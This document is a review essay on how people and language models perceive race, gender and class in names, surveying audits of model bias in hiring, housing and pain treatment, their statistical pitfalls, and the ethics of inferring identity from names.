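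The result shows why a correlation can't replace a comparison of distributions. Suppose people's average ratings for three names are 2, 4 and 6, and a model's are 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2. The correlation is 1, although the model rates the three names almost the same. A correlation can also hide ratings that are too extreme. When a list consists mostly of clearly migrant and clearly Dutch names, a model that gives every name in one group a 1 and every name in the other a 7 will correlate strongly with people, even if it gets every ambiguous name wrong.

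The researchers also set the temperature almost to zero, so each model gave practically the same answer each time it received the same prompt. This suited their purpose of finding models that read the names roughly as Dutch people do. But it means the study compares people's averages with single answers from each model, so measuring disagreement would take a separate test.

### Names that a model wrote

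An older study, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), instead asked people to interpret names that a model had produced. To create names for a test of Anthropic's Claude 2.0, the researchers had a language model list ten first names for each combination of race and gender, then added surnames common in each group, mostly from census figures. They showed human raters 198 passages containing the names and asked which race or ethnicity most people would associate with each.

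The raters gave the intended answer every time for the Asian and white names, 87 percent of the time for the Hispanic names, 75 percent for the Native American names and 58 percent for the Black names. They had trouble with Jada Williams and Naomi Green, among others. These results resemble those from the surveys of people, in which common Black surnames such as Williams did little to signal race without a distinctive first name.

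Most Black Americans have names that white Americans also use, so the model's list, which included Jada and Naomi, may be closer to a real group of Black applicants than a list made up of names like Lakisha. But the list was a weak signal of race to human readers. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why Claude 2.0's decisions differed less for Black names than for others.

That suggestion assumes that Claude 2.0 also found the names ambiguous. It may have, but 58 percent is the rate for human raters, and the model might have recognized Jada Williams as a Black woman's name every time. Raters' answers show what a name signals to people, but researchers have to ask the model to find out whether the name signals the same thing to it.

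### Simulated people who agree too much

One possible way to get a full distribution from a model is to have it answer in the role of many different people, each with a stated age, sex, race and education. Researchers call this *silicon sampling*. Most of the work concerns opinions on politics and values, so it is indirect evidence about names, but it measures the same kind of variation that a perception distribution records.

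Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer 30 times in place of each of the 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey. The questions covered immigration and the acceptability of various kinds of behavior. The model's averages were moderately close to the real ones, but its answers varied less than people's. Lam and colleagues set the temperature to 1, so a very low temperature does not explain the reduced variation.

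Nobody knows whether the same loss of variance would occur with names, but a hypothetical example shows its possible effect. When people either read a name as Black or don't, the variance of their answers is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who do. For a name that 65 percent of people read as Black, the variance is 0.2275. If a model kept the majority answer but only a quarter of the variance, about 94 percent of its simulated readers would read the name as Black. For a name that 95 percent of people read as Black, the simulated share would be about 99 percent. The 30-point difference between the two names would shrink to about 5 points.

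*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a likely source of the problem. Two 40-year-old white women who recruit for banks in Ohio may read Jasmine differently because only one of them went to school with a Jasmine. A model that has only their description has no such memories to draw on, so it tends to give both women the answer the description suggests. Its answers therefore may not be what survey simulations take them to be, which is random draws from the real people who fit a description. If they were, the description would predict simulated answers about as well as it predicts real ones. The paper also cites earlier work by Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, in which GPT-3.5 gave almost identical answers every time to some subtle questions. According to the paper, such findings don't show that the variation is reduced by the training companies use to make models helpful and safe.

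Matching the distribution of answers to each question may still not be enough to simulate real people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested six models on two American social surveys. They treated each person's full set of answers as a point and measured how far each real person was from the nearest simulated one, relative to the distance between samples of real people. All six models left some real people with no close counterpart. In the main tests, they did worse than a crude method that picks each answer at random from the real distribution for that question, regardless of the other answers.

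The same weakness would be a problem for any study that depends on both the race and the class people infer from a name. A model could correctly predict what percentage of readers think Jamal is Black and what percentage think he is poor, but still be wrong about how much those two groups overlap.

Asking a model for the percentages directly may work better than having it play the respondents. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Meister and colleagues in which models described a group's distribution of answers better than they simulated it. It also cites studies in which simulated respondents flattened or caricatured groups. Researchers could ask a model what percentage of American adults would read each of the 600 surveyed names as Black, then compare its estimates with the published shares.

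Giving a simulated person a name instead of a demographic label changes what a language model writes. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared the two methods by having models describe themselves in character. With names, the descriptions varied more and contained fewer words that distinguish one group from the others. Models playing Hispanic characters sometimes answered in a language other than English when given an explicit label, but almost never when given a name. Names may evoke a richer picture of a person than labels do, or the models may not always have connected the name with a group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also reports that results depend on the cue. It used names from North Carolina voter records for which at least 90 percent of bearers belonged to the intended group. The names were therefore chosen by who has them, not by how people perceive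 them.

### Why a model can't validate its own test

Researchers who test a model for discrimination often check the names they use by asking a model what those names signal. This check can answer one question about the study, but researchers sometimes use it to answer others.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight platforms on the same résumés under 18 names, with models that included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3. The study then asked each model for the likely gender and ethnicity associated with every name, and all of them gave the intended answers. Webster is careful to conclude only that the models picked up the signal, and relies on census and voter data for evidence that the names work as demographic signals. Those records show who has a name, but not what readers assume about that person.

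Checking that a model links names to the intended groups is useful, especially when a study finds no difference between those groups. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a test of five models, acknowledges that it did not measure how clearly each model read the names, so a weak effect could mean that some read them less clearly than others. Without such a check, a model that recognizes the difference between Black and white applicants' names but treats the applicants equally looks the same as one that does not recognize it. Even a model that correctly labels Jamal Washington's race when asked may not make that connection while scoring his résumé.

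Researchers can overstate a model's bias if they use its answers to decide which names to study. Suppose a study begins with ten Black names. The model associates four of them with Black people and scores those applicants 5 points lower, but it treats the other six like white names. The average gap across all ten names is 2 points. If the researchers keep only the four names that the model labels as Black, the gap becomes 5 points. Real Black applicants have names of both kinds, so 5 points overstates the gap they would face on average. The model's behavior is the same in both cases, and the gap grows only because the researchers chose the names using the association they set out to measure.

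Some recent studies deliberately use names that reflect a language model's own associations. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) used 36 names that GPT-4o wrote for startup founders from six origins. The researchers did not check the names with human raters or with software that predicts ethnicity. This design can test how models respond to names that GPT-4o associates with each origin, but it can't show how they would treat a typical group of founders. GPT-4o's associations may also differ from those of other companies' models.

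*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) started with the most frequent real names for each group in Rosenman and colleagues' voter data, then used an embedding program to select 200 names that were closest to one group and furthest from the others. This approach builds on the 2017 method and shares its limitation, which is that a name's position in an embedding does not show how people read it. Starting with frequent names reduces the problem that van Loon and colleagues found, but names that are common among Asian voters in six Southern states may still be rare in the text used to train the program.

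Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a less direct check in *Prestige over merit*. They had GPT-4o-mini review scientific papers under 40 invented authors' names, chosen with methods validated in earlier research. As further support, they note that the careers an OpenAI model wrote for the same names differed by race and gender. This shows that the names affected a model's output, but not that race caused the difference, because a model could also write a different career for a name that suggests poverty or immigration, or for one that was less common in its training data.

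Using several models doesn't remove the circularity. All four models in *AgentFairBench* agreed on the race of every name, but models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, so their agreement is not four independent pieces of evidence about people. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers may reflect the same associations the benchmark is supposed to measure, and that more calls to models would not fix this. They originally offered the model panel as a substitute for human raters and recruited the ten volunteers after reviewers asked for evidence from people.

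Oldenhof and colleagues avoided this circularity by choosing the names for their experiment from 65 participants' ratings, and they compared each model with those ratings separately. They then dropped GEITje because the test relies on Ayoub sounding like a migrant's name, and GEITje made the opposite association. This was reasonable, but it limits their conclusion that many models have associations like those of Dutch people. The conclusion applies only to the seven remaining models, which had also passed a test of their knowledge of Straattaal.

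## Experiments on how a name changes a language model's decisions

In a *name-based model audit*, researchers change only the name in a language model's input and compare the outputs to see whether the name affects the model's decisions. They took this design from correspondence audits such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's, and several also reused the names.

### From many employers to one model

A language model keeps no memory of one request when it answers the next, so researchers can submit the same résumé to it under every name on their list and compare its answers. An employer who received the same résumé six times would notice. Requests are also cheap, with a full run of *AgentFairBench* (1,080 requests) costing about $2.20 on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

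The drawback is that the audit tests one model instead of a population of employers. The callback rates in Boston and Chicago averaged the decisions of many people. If a model advances an applicant in 60 of 100 identical requests, the 60 percent describes only how much that model's answers vary. More requests make the estimate for that model more precise but don't show how any other model would answer. One model's behavior can still matter a great deal. Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that a biased model would carry its bias into every case, without the variation between individuals that lets people notice one biased clinician.

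Models often are inconsistent. In AgentFairBench, Claude Haiku gave the same score to a repeated, identical prompt only 35 percent of the time. A difference between names is evidence of bias only if it exceeds this noise, and the comparison is easy to get wrong. Suppose the name has no effect and the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then

average difference between 2 answers = 1.128σ

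average gap between the highest and lowest of 6 answers = 2.534σ.

Many audits use six kinds of name, such as those of white, Black and Hispanic men and women. A researcher who compares the spread across all six with the difference between two repeated runs will find a ratio of 2.25 even if the names have no effect. An earlier draft of AgentFairBench made this mistake and treated a ratio of 2.4 as a substantial disparity. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model says yes 10 percent of the time whatever the name, two repeated runs will disagree 18 percent of the time, but six answers will not all be the same 47 percent of the time.

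Employers in a correspondence audit judge applications as they normally do, but researchers testing a model also have to choose what to ask it. They can ask for a score, a yes or no, or a ranking of several applicants, and each could give a different result.

Human perceptions matter even though no person reads the prompts, because names that people associate with the intended group allow a fair comparison between a model and human employers. Names chosen by frequency come closer to showing how a model would treat typical applicants. Names chosen by their position in an embedding show how the model treats names that another program already links to a group.

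### The audits of 2024

Most of the 2026 studies start from three audits published in 2024. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions …?*, An and colleagues changed applicants' names in prompts for hiring e-mails. According to Young and Matthews, the e-mails favored white applicants over Hispanic ones, but the pattern was idiosyncratic and depended on the wording of the prompt.

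Nghiem and colleagues, in *"You Gotta Be a Doctor, Lin"*, simulated hiring and salary decisions with more than 750,000 prompts. Candidates with white women's names did best across 40 occupations, and recommended salaries for equally qualified candidates differed by up to 5 percent depending on the name. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* reports that some groups did well when the model compared candidates for a job but badly when it set salaries one person at a time.

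Haim and colleagues, in *What's in a Name? Auditing Large Language Models for Race and Gender Bias*, asked language models for advice with 42 prompt templates and found that Black women's names drew the least advantageous answers. A year earlier, Tamkin and colleagues had found that Claude 2.0 tended to favor women and minorities. The four studies used different models, names, tasks and measures, so it is unclear which of these caused the disagreement.

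### Small advantages for minority names in hiring

AgentFairBench tested three Claude models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on invented profiles for hiring, lending and emergency-room triage, in which the name was the only demographic information. To check whether differences between groups could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the group labels within each set of scores 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones.

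Four of the 34 combinations of model, task and prompt passed this test after correction for the number of tests, all in hiring. In all four, white men's names had the lowest average score, between 1.4 and 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. With the simplest prompt, Claude Sonnet advanced 50.0 percent of applicants with white men's names and 64.6 percent of those with Black women's names.

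The evidence that names make some difference is stronger than the evidence about which group they favor. Two more combinations narrowly missed significance, and one of them put Black men's names last, with a gap of 4.5 points, the largest in the study. The researchers also split the hiring profiles into an older and a newer half, found white men's names last in both, and put the probability of this happening by chance at 2.8 percent. That is the probability that white men in particular would come last twice, but nobody had predicted that result. The probability that the same group, whichever it was, would come last in both halves is one in six.

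The volunteers who rated the study's names recognized the intended race but often read the Black names as lower status. If the models had marked applicants down for seeming poor, Black applicants would have lost points, so perceived class doesn't explain why white men came last. Pronunciation might explain it, since people rated the white men's names second hardest to pronounce of the six groups. But when the researchers dropped every name that shared a surname with the hardest one, the direction of the result held in three of the four cases.

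The Audit Decides the Verdict reused 12 of AgentFairBench's profiles for each task but took its 40 full names from Elder and Hayes's database of names that people had rated. Most readers would therefore probably recognize the intended groups, but the names' class associations were not separated from race. The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five models from different companies and fixed the main test before collecting any data. They planned 36 comparisons, covering three tasks, three question formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and women's against men's). None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

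Hiring ratings nevertheless favored Black names slightly, as in AgentFairBench. On a scale of 1 to 5, Black names scored 0.047 higher than white ones (margin of error 0.002 to 0.092), or about 1 percent of the scale. The two studies share profiles but not names, so their agreement is some evidence that the small advantage doesn't depend on a few unusual names. It could still depend on the profiles.

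Effects were larger when the model had less information. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, 19 models read short self-introductions from a pool of 211 and answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. In one text, the speaker enjoys quiet moments at home and is happy with routine. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers across the 19 models when a minority name replaced a white one.

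| Names | "Hireable" | "Self-disciplined" |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | +7.6 points | −2.6 points |
| Black | +3.1 points | −6.0 points |
| Asian | +3.0 points | −3.1 points |
| Hispanic | −0.1 points | −2.8 points |

The paper suggests that companies overcorrected when they trained their models not to discriminate by name in hiring, the form of bias that outsiders test most often. This is plausible, but the study did not compare models before and after such training, and the theory doesn't explain why Hispanic names gained no advantage.

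The names are also a weak point. The researcher chose them with an embedding program and never tested them on people. The voter data they came from has no Arab category, so the program picked the Arab names out of "Other", and the resulting list includes Arlene and Rajesh. It also includes Jasmin, while other researchers have used Jasmine to signal Black applicants. The list of Black names includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which many Americans may not read as Black, since Johfre found that people tend to read older-sounding names as white. Misplaced names probably shrink the gaps, so well-tested names might have produced larger ones.

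### The order of the names and the form of the question

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* tests a result from Martin Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a study of how models allocate charitable aid. In that study, the same models favored minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalized some of them when they ranked requests side by side. If this pattern held generally, it could explain why earlier audits disagreed.

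Lukk's result did not hold in hiring, lending or triage. In hiring, the treatment of Black applicants differed between the two formats by 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.15 to 0.17. That margin was wide, so the researchers added 12,000 more ranked applications, which let them rule out a hiring penalty for Black names as large as the biggest ranking penalty Lukk had found. They could not rule out a penalty that large for lending or triage. They also let models rank applicants equally, which Lukk did not, so forcing a strict order may account for part of the original result.

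An applicant's position in the list did matter. Being listed first of four gained an applicant 0.11 places, about twice the effect of any group of names, though the difference was within the margin of error. The effect comparable to that of the names came from list position, although Young and Matthews cite the study as evidence that the choice between rating and ranking can matter as much as the names.

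Position mattered far more when models had to choose between two names. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) collected 300,000 answers from small models run on the researchers' own computers. Each model filled a blank in a sentence, such as one about the next director of ten teams, with one of two given names. The models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to choose the name listed first as the one listed second. Bhetwal and colleagues randomized the order so that position wouldn't favor one group on average. But when a model nearly always picks the name listed first, its answers can show little effect of anything else.

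They conclude that models prefer names more common among white people, but their regression shows this for only three of the five models, and the other two leaned slightly the other way. All five preferred women's names to men's. The choice of names may explain why the results were consistent for sex but not for race. The list consists of the 500 most popular names for each sex in the 1980s and 2010s. Most of these names reveal the bearer's sex, but many, like Ashley and Joshua, are common among both Black and white families. People would often see no racial difference between two names on the list, so the experiment could have missed a strong racial preference.

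Asking models to rank applications can also produce uninformative ties, a problem that single ratings avoid. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* showed models four copies of one application, each under a name associated with a different race, and every model ranked them equal every time. The models did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties were not specific to race. When asked the purpose of either kind of request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. To get informative rankings, the researchers had to mix stronger and weaker applications, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality. Models described only 2 percent of these mixed sets as bias tests.

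In a side experiment in the same study, a reworded instruction seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points compared with white applicants'. The researchers found that their schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

### Associations that do not reach the decision

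The 19 models in the annotation study were more likely to label people with Black names hireable and less likely to label them self-disciplined. Employers normally prefer self-disciplined applicants, so how a model labels a person's traits seems to be a poor guide to its decision about them.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested this with 30 Chilean surnames. Ten were elite, ten were common, and ten were rare with no known status, to check whether models were simply treating unusual names as prestigious. Eight models first divided 100 probability points among universities or schools of different prestige for a person with each surname. They then scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with the same evidence under each name.

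| Model | Extra probability of high status for elite surnames | Change in decision score for elite surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 points | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 points | +0.05 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 points | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 points | −1.37 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 points | +0.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 points | −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 points | +0.15 |
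| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 points | −1.27 |

Both columns compare elite surnames with common ones. Gemini had the strongest association but almost no difference in its decisions. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model with a statistically detectable advantage for elite names, and it was small. In the earlier formula for class, the difference in perceived class is large for these models, but the effect of perceived class is close to zero, so their product is also close to zero. The surnames therefore changed what the models inferred about class without violating excludability for these decisions.

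The correlation between association and decision across the eight models was 0.20, which Abdullah X rightly treats as imprecise. With so few models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to stand out from chance. The evidence that the effects on decisions are small is stronger, because for five models the data rule out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

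The models had four kinds of legitimate evidence about each candidate, and usually explicit weights for them, so names could have little effect on the decisions. Removing the weights did not produce a reliable elite advantage either. However, Qwen 3.7 Max scored candidates 3.3 points lower with a common surname than with no name, and 5.8 points lower with a rare surname. An audit that only compared names with each other would have missed most of this effect.

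The choice of surnames rests on earlier research that used records of more than four million Santiago residents to map where people with each surname live. Nobody asked Chileans what class they associate with these 30 names. In American surveys, the class of the families who use a name is a good predictor of the class people perceive for Black names but a poor one for white names, so a Chilean recruiter may associate the elite surnames with class less strongly than Gemini does. The study therefore can't show whether the models treat these surnames more fairly than Chilean recruiters would, but its comparison between a model's associations and its decisions still holds, because Abdullah X measured both in the models.

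### Apartments and painkillers

Studies outside hiring have found little effect of names. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, gave three models requests from 150 invented renters in New York and asked them to pick five apartments from 120 real ones. Some requests had no name, some ended with a white or Black name, and some mentioned a housing voucher. Of 48 comparisons, 47 showed no statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In the other, Claude Opus 5 picked apartments that were $27.60 a month cheaper for renters with vouchers.

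The models did respond to information that should matter. When Lo changed one sentence to make rent the top priority instead of commuting time, the median rent of the picks fell by $646 a month. Adding a name to the request changed the average rent of GPT-5.6 Luna's picks by less than $10. Lo estimates that the experiment would probably have detected a difference of $350 a month but not one of $50.

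Lo took the first names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's list and used Gaddis's work only to check how educated the mothers who chose them were. The white and Black names were not matched on this measure. Of the 18 white names, 11 came from the quarter of white names with the most educated mothers. None of the 14 Black names came from the equivalent quarter of Black names, and two, Latoya and Tamika, came from the quarter with the least educated mothers. Because the white and Black names shared one set of surnames, such as Baker and Carter, only the first name signalled race. Human readers would probably have missed that signal more often than with a name like Jamal Washington.

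Lo argues that the mismatch in class strengthens the finding of no gap, because race and class would both have counted against the Black names. This holds only if the models would penalize names for both. If they favored Black names, as models seem to do slightly in hiring, and penalized names that suggested poverty, the two effects could cancel out.

Young and Matthews tested language models on pain treatment, where American doctors have long undertreated minority patients. They ran 24 configurations of 17 models on clinical cases that sometimes stated the patient's race and sex and sometimes gave only a name. With either format, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Results varied far more between models and settings than between patients. The white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses,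 depending on the configuration.

For the six cases they wrote themselves, the researchers used familiar names such as Lakisha Washington and chose the Hispanic and Asian names without testing them. Those names, such as Maria Hernandez and Wei Zhang, probably signal ethnicity clearly, since people in the surveys recognized similar names about nine times in ten. The smaller of the two studies could have missed differences of around 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations, so it is much weaker evidence of equal treatment than the larger one.

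### Why opposite results can both be correct

One audit can correctly find that a model favors Black applicants while another correctly finds that it penalizes them, if the Black names in one audit suggest a lower social class than those in the other.

As an invented example, a model adds 2 points to the score of an applicant it takes for Black and subtracts 4 from one it takes for poor. Let *d* be the share of Black names that the model reads as poor minus the share of white names that it reads that way. The Black applicants' average advantage is then

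2 − 4*d*.

If *d* is 0.7, Black applicants score 0.8 points lower than white applicants. If the Black names come from better-educated families and *d* is 0.2, Black applicants score 1.2 points higher, even though the model follows the same rule in both audits.

Two models that follow this rule could also give opposite results for the same list. In AgentFairBench's test of perceptions, one model described none of the Black names as lower status and another described 93 percent of them that way, while neither described any white name that way. Under the invented rule, the first model would favor Black applicants by 2 points and the second would penalize them by 1.7.

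How an audit signals race can also change the direction of the bias it finds. In the annotation study, when the researcher rewrote texts in African American Vernacular English instead of changing the name, the share of "hireable" answers fell by 30 percentage points, and fell for all 19 models. The dialect may suggest less education as well as race, so it is not a purer measure of racial bias than a name. But a test that used only names would have suggested that these models favor Black applicants.

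AgentFairBench cites work by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions against bias suppressed disparities in bare hiring prompts but stopped working once the prompts contained realistic detail. Liu and colleagues (2024) sent 168,000 housing prompts to GPT-4 and found that it steered people of different races toward different neighborhoods. Lo's models could only choose from a fixed list, so Lo's and Liu's studies tested different decisions.

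Gao and colleagues (2026), cited in The Audit Decides the Verdict, found that the direction of bias reversed between older and newer models, so a 2024 finding may have been correct about a model that few people still use.

Some audits will get opposite results by chance, which is likely when effects are as small as those in the recent hiring audits. If the true effect is half the size of an audit's standard error, the estimate will have the wrong sign about 31 percent of the time. Two audits contradict each other only if they used the same model, names, task and question and their margins of error don't overlap. No two audits described here meet these conditions. Their differing results are still evidence against any claim that language models in general favor or penalize Black applicants.

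## Arguments about which computational uses of name perceptions are justified

Most model audits use invented applicants, so they don't mislabel real people. Programs that infer race or gender usually label real people, and researchers disagree about whether anyone should use them. Gautam and colleagues argue that researchers who build language software should show restraint. Three of the four authors are transgender, and they say common inference tools probably could not make sense of their names.

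### Studying names without labelling people

Gautam and colleagues' judgment of a computational use of names depends on whether the researcher wants to study names themselves or use names to study people.

| Use | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what a model associates with a name | Does it link Madeleine with kindness? | Acceptable |
| Show that a model's associations match people's | It links Marius with "he", as many people do | Acceptable |
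| Measure bias with invented people whose names the researcher assigns to a group | Invented people whom the researcher assumes to be women | Marginally acceptable |
| Report findings about real people's identities from their names alone | Counting the women among a field's authors | Unacceptable |

They also accept research on what people perceive in names, and cite King's work on occupational stereotypes and Gaddis's surveys as examples.

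Critics object to labelling real people partly because researchers can't know how often a tool mislabels a population without asking people in it. A check on mostly American social scientists is weak evidence of how accurate the tool is for users in India. Critics also object because labels can cause harm. Wrong labels can insult people, and even correct ones can endanger members of a persecuted minority.

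Support for using name perceptions with invented people is lukewarm because of a smaller worry, that treating a name as exclusively female strengthens the belief that names have a fixed sex. An audit can avoid most of this problem by claiming only that surveyed readers assume someone named Emily is a woman.

Their other guiding questions are where and when the names were in use, whether the project needs software at all, whom it could harm, who gains power from it, and whether it is still worth doing. The ethics statement of *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* illustrates the approach by describing a set of names as "female-associated" and stating that a first name does not determine anyone's gender, race or abilities.

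### Weitman's rule about givers and bearers

Gautam and colleagues support their position with a rule from Weitman's *Some Methodological Issues in Quantitative Onomastics* (1981) that researchers must draw inferences "to the givers of these names, not to their bearers", and only about groups such as classes or generations, never about individual parents. Weitman, a sociologist, was comparing generations of parents using a century of first names from Israel's population registry.

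The rule makes sense for first names because parents choose them. The New York birth records fit it well because they link names to the race and schooling of mothers. So does a study that Lockhart and colleagues describe from Indramayu, a district in Indonesia, where parents' choice of a Javanese, Indonesian or Arabic name is a strong sign of how religious they are.

But Weitman offered the rule as a condition for sound research and did not discuss dignity or harm, so it can't support the ethical half of the argument. The rule also doesn't cover perception. If most people in a survey take DaShawn for a Black man, that supports a conclusion about the respondents, who neither gave the name nor bear it. The rule is hard to apply to adults who choose their own names, since giver and bearer are then the same person. Gautam and colleagues cite a study in which half of the gender-nonconforming people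 who changed their names picked a gender-neutral one. A tool that assigns such people a gender overrides a choice they may have made to avoid being assigned one.

Weitman's figures show why it matters whether a researcher is studying names or people. In the registry, 658 first names covered 73 percent of the population. Names with ten or fewer bearers made up 91 percent of all names but covered 3 percent of people, although the count treated spelling variants as separate names. A program that read only the 658 common names correctly would be right for 73 percent of people but less than 1 percent of names.

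### Describing a judgment and endorsing it

Gautam and colleagues distinguish between showing that a model's associations match some group's judgments and saying that they should. Researchers can report that a model links the name Kevin with a lower-class background, as many Germans do, without endorsing that stereotype, but a company that trains its model to keep the link because people think that way endorses the stereotype and will help to spread it.

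In perception modelling, "should" can mean two things. A team may mean that its model should accurately report what recruiters think when someone asks, as an opinion poll should match public opinion. The team may instead mean that the model should treat Kevin as recruiters do, and the objection applies to this second meaning.

Predicting perceptions and making decisions can be hard to separate in practice, because one program can do both. Training a model on what recruiters infer from names might change how it scores applicants in an unrelated task. In the test with Chilean surnames, strong associations seldom affected the models' decisions, but those models had not been trained on people's prejudices. A team could check for such a change by running the same name-based audit on the model before and after training.

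### What follows if perceptions depend on context

Gautam and colleagues stress that perceptions of names vary with context and are not universal. Someone might draw three conclusions about models from this, and each needs an extra premise.

A program can represent perceptions of names by taking the population as an input, just as *G* appears in the definition of a perception distribution. Even a spreadsheet of Gaddis's results represents how one group of Americans read 200 first names in 2014 and 2015. The strongest conclusion, that models can't represent these perceptions at all, would follow only if a program had to interpret a name the same way in every context.

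A better argument for the same conclusion is that how a recruiter reads a name depends on personal memories that no description of the recruiter includes. This makes individual recruiters hard to predict, but the share of a large group that reads a name a certain way can still be stable, as it was for white names in two American surveys taken seven years apart.

Context does rule out a program that gives one answer for everybody. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95 percent of Italian readers take Andrea for a man and 95 percent of German readers take Andrea for a woman. On the distance measure used earlier to compare models with people, the two countries are 90 points apart. Distances of this kind obey the triangle inequality:

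D(Italy, Germany) ≤ D(Italy, model) + D(model, Germany).

Any single answer about Andrea is therefore at least 45 points off for one of the countries. A program avoids this problem if readers first enter the country they live in.

A more modest conclusion is that a model can represent perceptions only for a stated population, time and task. This requires the extra premise that nobody can call a prediction accurate without saying whose answers it should match. That premise is hard to dispute, so the argument succeeds.

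The list of context that could be stated is endless, so a sensible limit is to state only what changes the answers by more than the intended use can tolerate. The surname and the form of the question clearly matter that much. Living in New York does not seem to, at least in Gaddis's rough comparison.

The triangle inequality also bounds a model's error when a test result for one group is applied to another. If a model is within 5 points of American adults, and recruiters are within 6 points of American adults, the model is within 11 points of recruiters. But establishing the 6-point figure requires surveying some recruiters.

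The last conclusion is that models could represent perceptions of names, but nobody should build them to do so. This conclusion requires the moral premises that the harm outweighs the benefit and that no narrower restriction would prevent the harm. The fact that perceptions vary with context establishes neither premise. If everybody in the world assumed that DaShawn grew up poor, a model that predicted this assumption could be abused just as easily. Variation adds only the risk that users will mistake one group's prejudice for a fact about the name, and stating whose perceptions the model predicts reduces that risk.

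Gautam and colleagues don't draw the last conclusion as a general rule, since they accept perception research and comparisons between models and people. Their position is closest to the modest one, and they judge harm case by case.

### The case for name proxies

Many researchers infer race or gender from names because their records contain nothing better. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* discusses the alternatives to using names, which were already in its data. Surveys are the best guide to how people identify, but the dataset covers too many researchers to survey them all. Employers and immigration authorities hold some of the information, but researchers can't publish those records or link them consistently to publications.

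American health agencies have the same problem. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* describes how they estimate the race of people in Medicare, the public health insurance program mainly for older Americans, from surnames and addresses. According to *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, France prohibits collecting such information by law, and Turkey avoids collecting it because it is politically sensitive.

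In some studies, the name itself is the right thing to measure. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of research on whether journals treat authors with East Asian names worse than authors with British names. If editors discriminate by name, the name they see matters more than how the author identifies.

Newer programs also make fewer errors. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, the best language model's gains over surname geocoding were largest for Black and Asian voters.

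The case for proxies is strongest when the goal is an estimate about a group, because researchers can correct a group total without knowing who was mislabelled. If a survey of part of the population shows how often the tool is right and wrong,

share labelled Black = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate.

Suppose a tool labels 12 percent of a bank's applicants as Black, and a survey shows that it correctly labels 60 percent of Black applicants and wrongly labels 4 percent of the others as Black. The true share of Black applicants is (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ (0.60 − 0.04), or 14 percent.

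Comparing loan approvals by race is harder because the tool's hit rate may differ between approved and rejected applicants. If the tool misses Black applicants more often in rich neighborhoods, and banks approve more loans there, applying the same correction to all applicants will give the wrong estimate of the racial gap in approvals.

### Uneven errors, power and the cost of refusing

Critics mainly reply that a tool with a lower average error rate can still misclassify the same people. Dasanaike, who ran the tests on voters, warns that language models may be less accurate for people with atypical names, such as multiracial people or those whose families have assimilated. Gender tools with only two labels misclassify every non-binary person, however accurately they distinguish men from women.

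Researchers often drop names that a tool is unsure about. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but changes who is in the data. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* found that confidence thresholds disproportionately excluded people from Asian countries and raised the overall error rate when unclassified names were counted as errors. Kozlowski and colleagues warn in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* that a threshold can undercount Black authors. Language models create a similar problem when they refuse to classify some names, and *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examines how these refusals bias later estimates.

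Better accuracy also doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate of a disparity. Dasanaike trained a small classifier on a language model's labels and used its probabilities to calculate uncertainty ranges for the gaps between racial groups. The ranges contained the true gap in five of 12 comparisons of turnout and neighborhood income, and in none of six comparisons of party registration. A statistical correction recovered the party gaps well but overshot on turnout and income when he applied it to surname geocoding. Researchers without data on race would struggle to tell whether the correction had worked.

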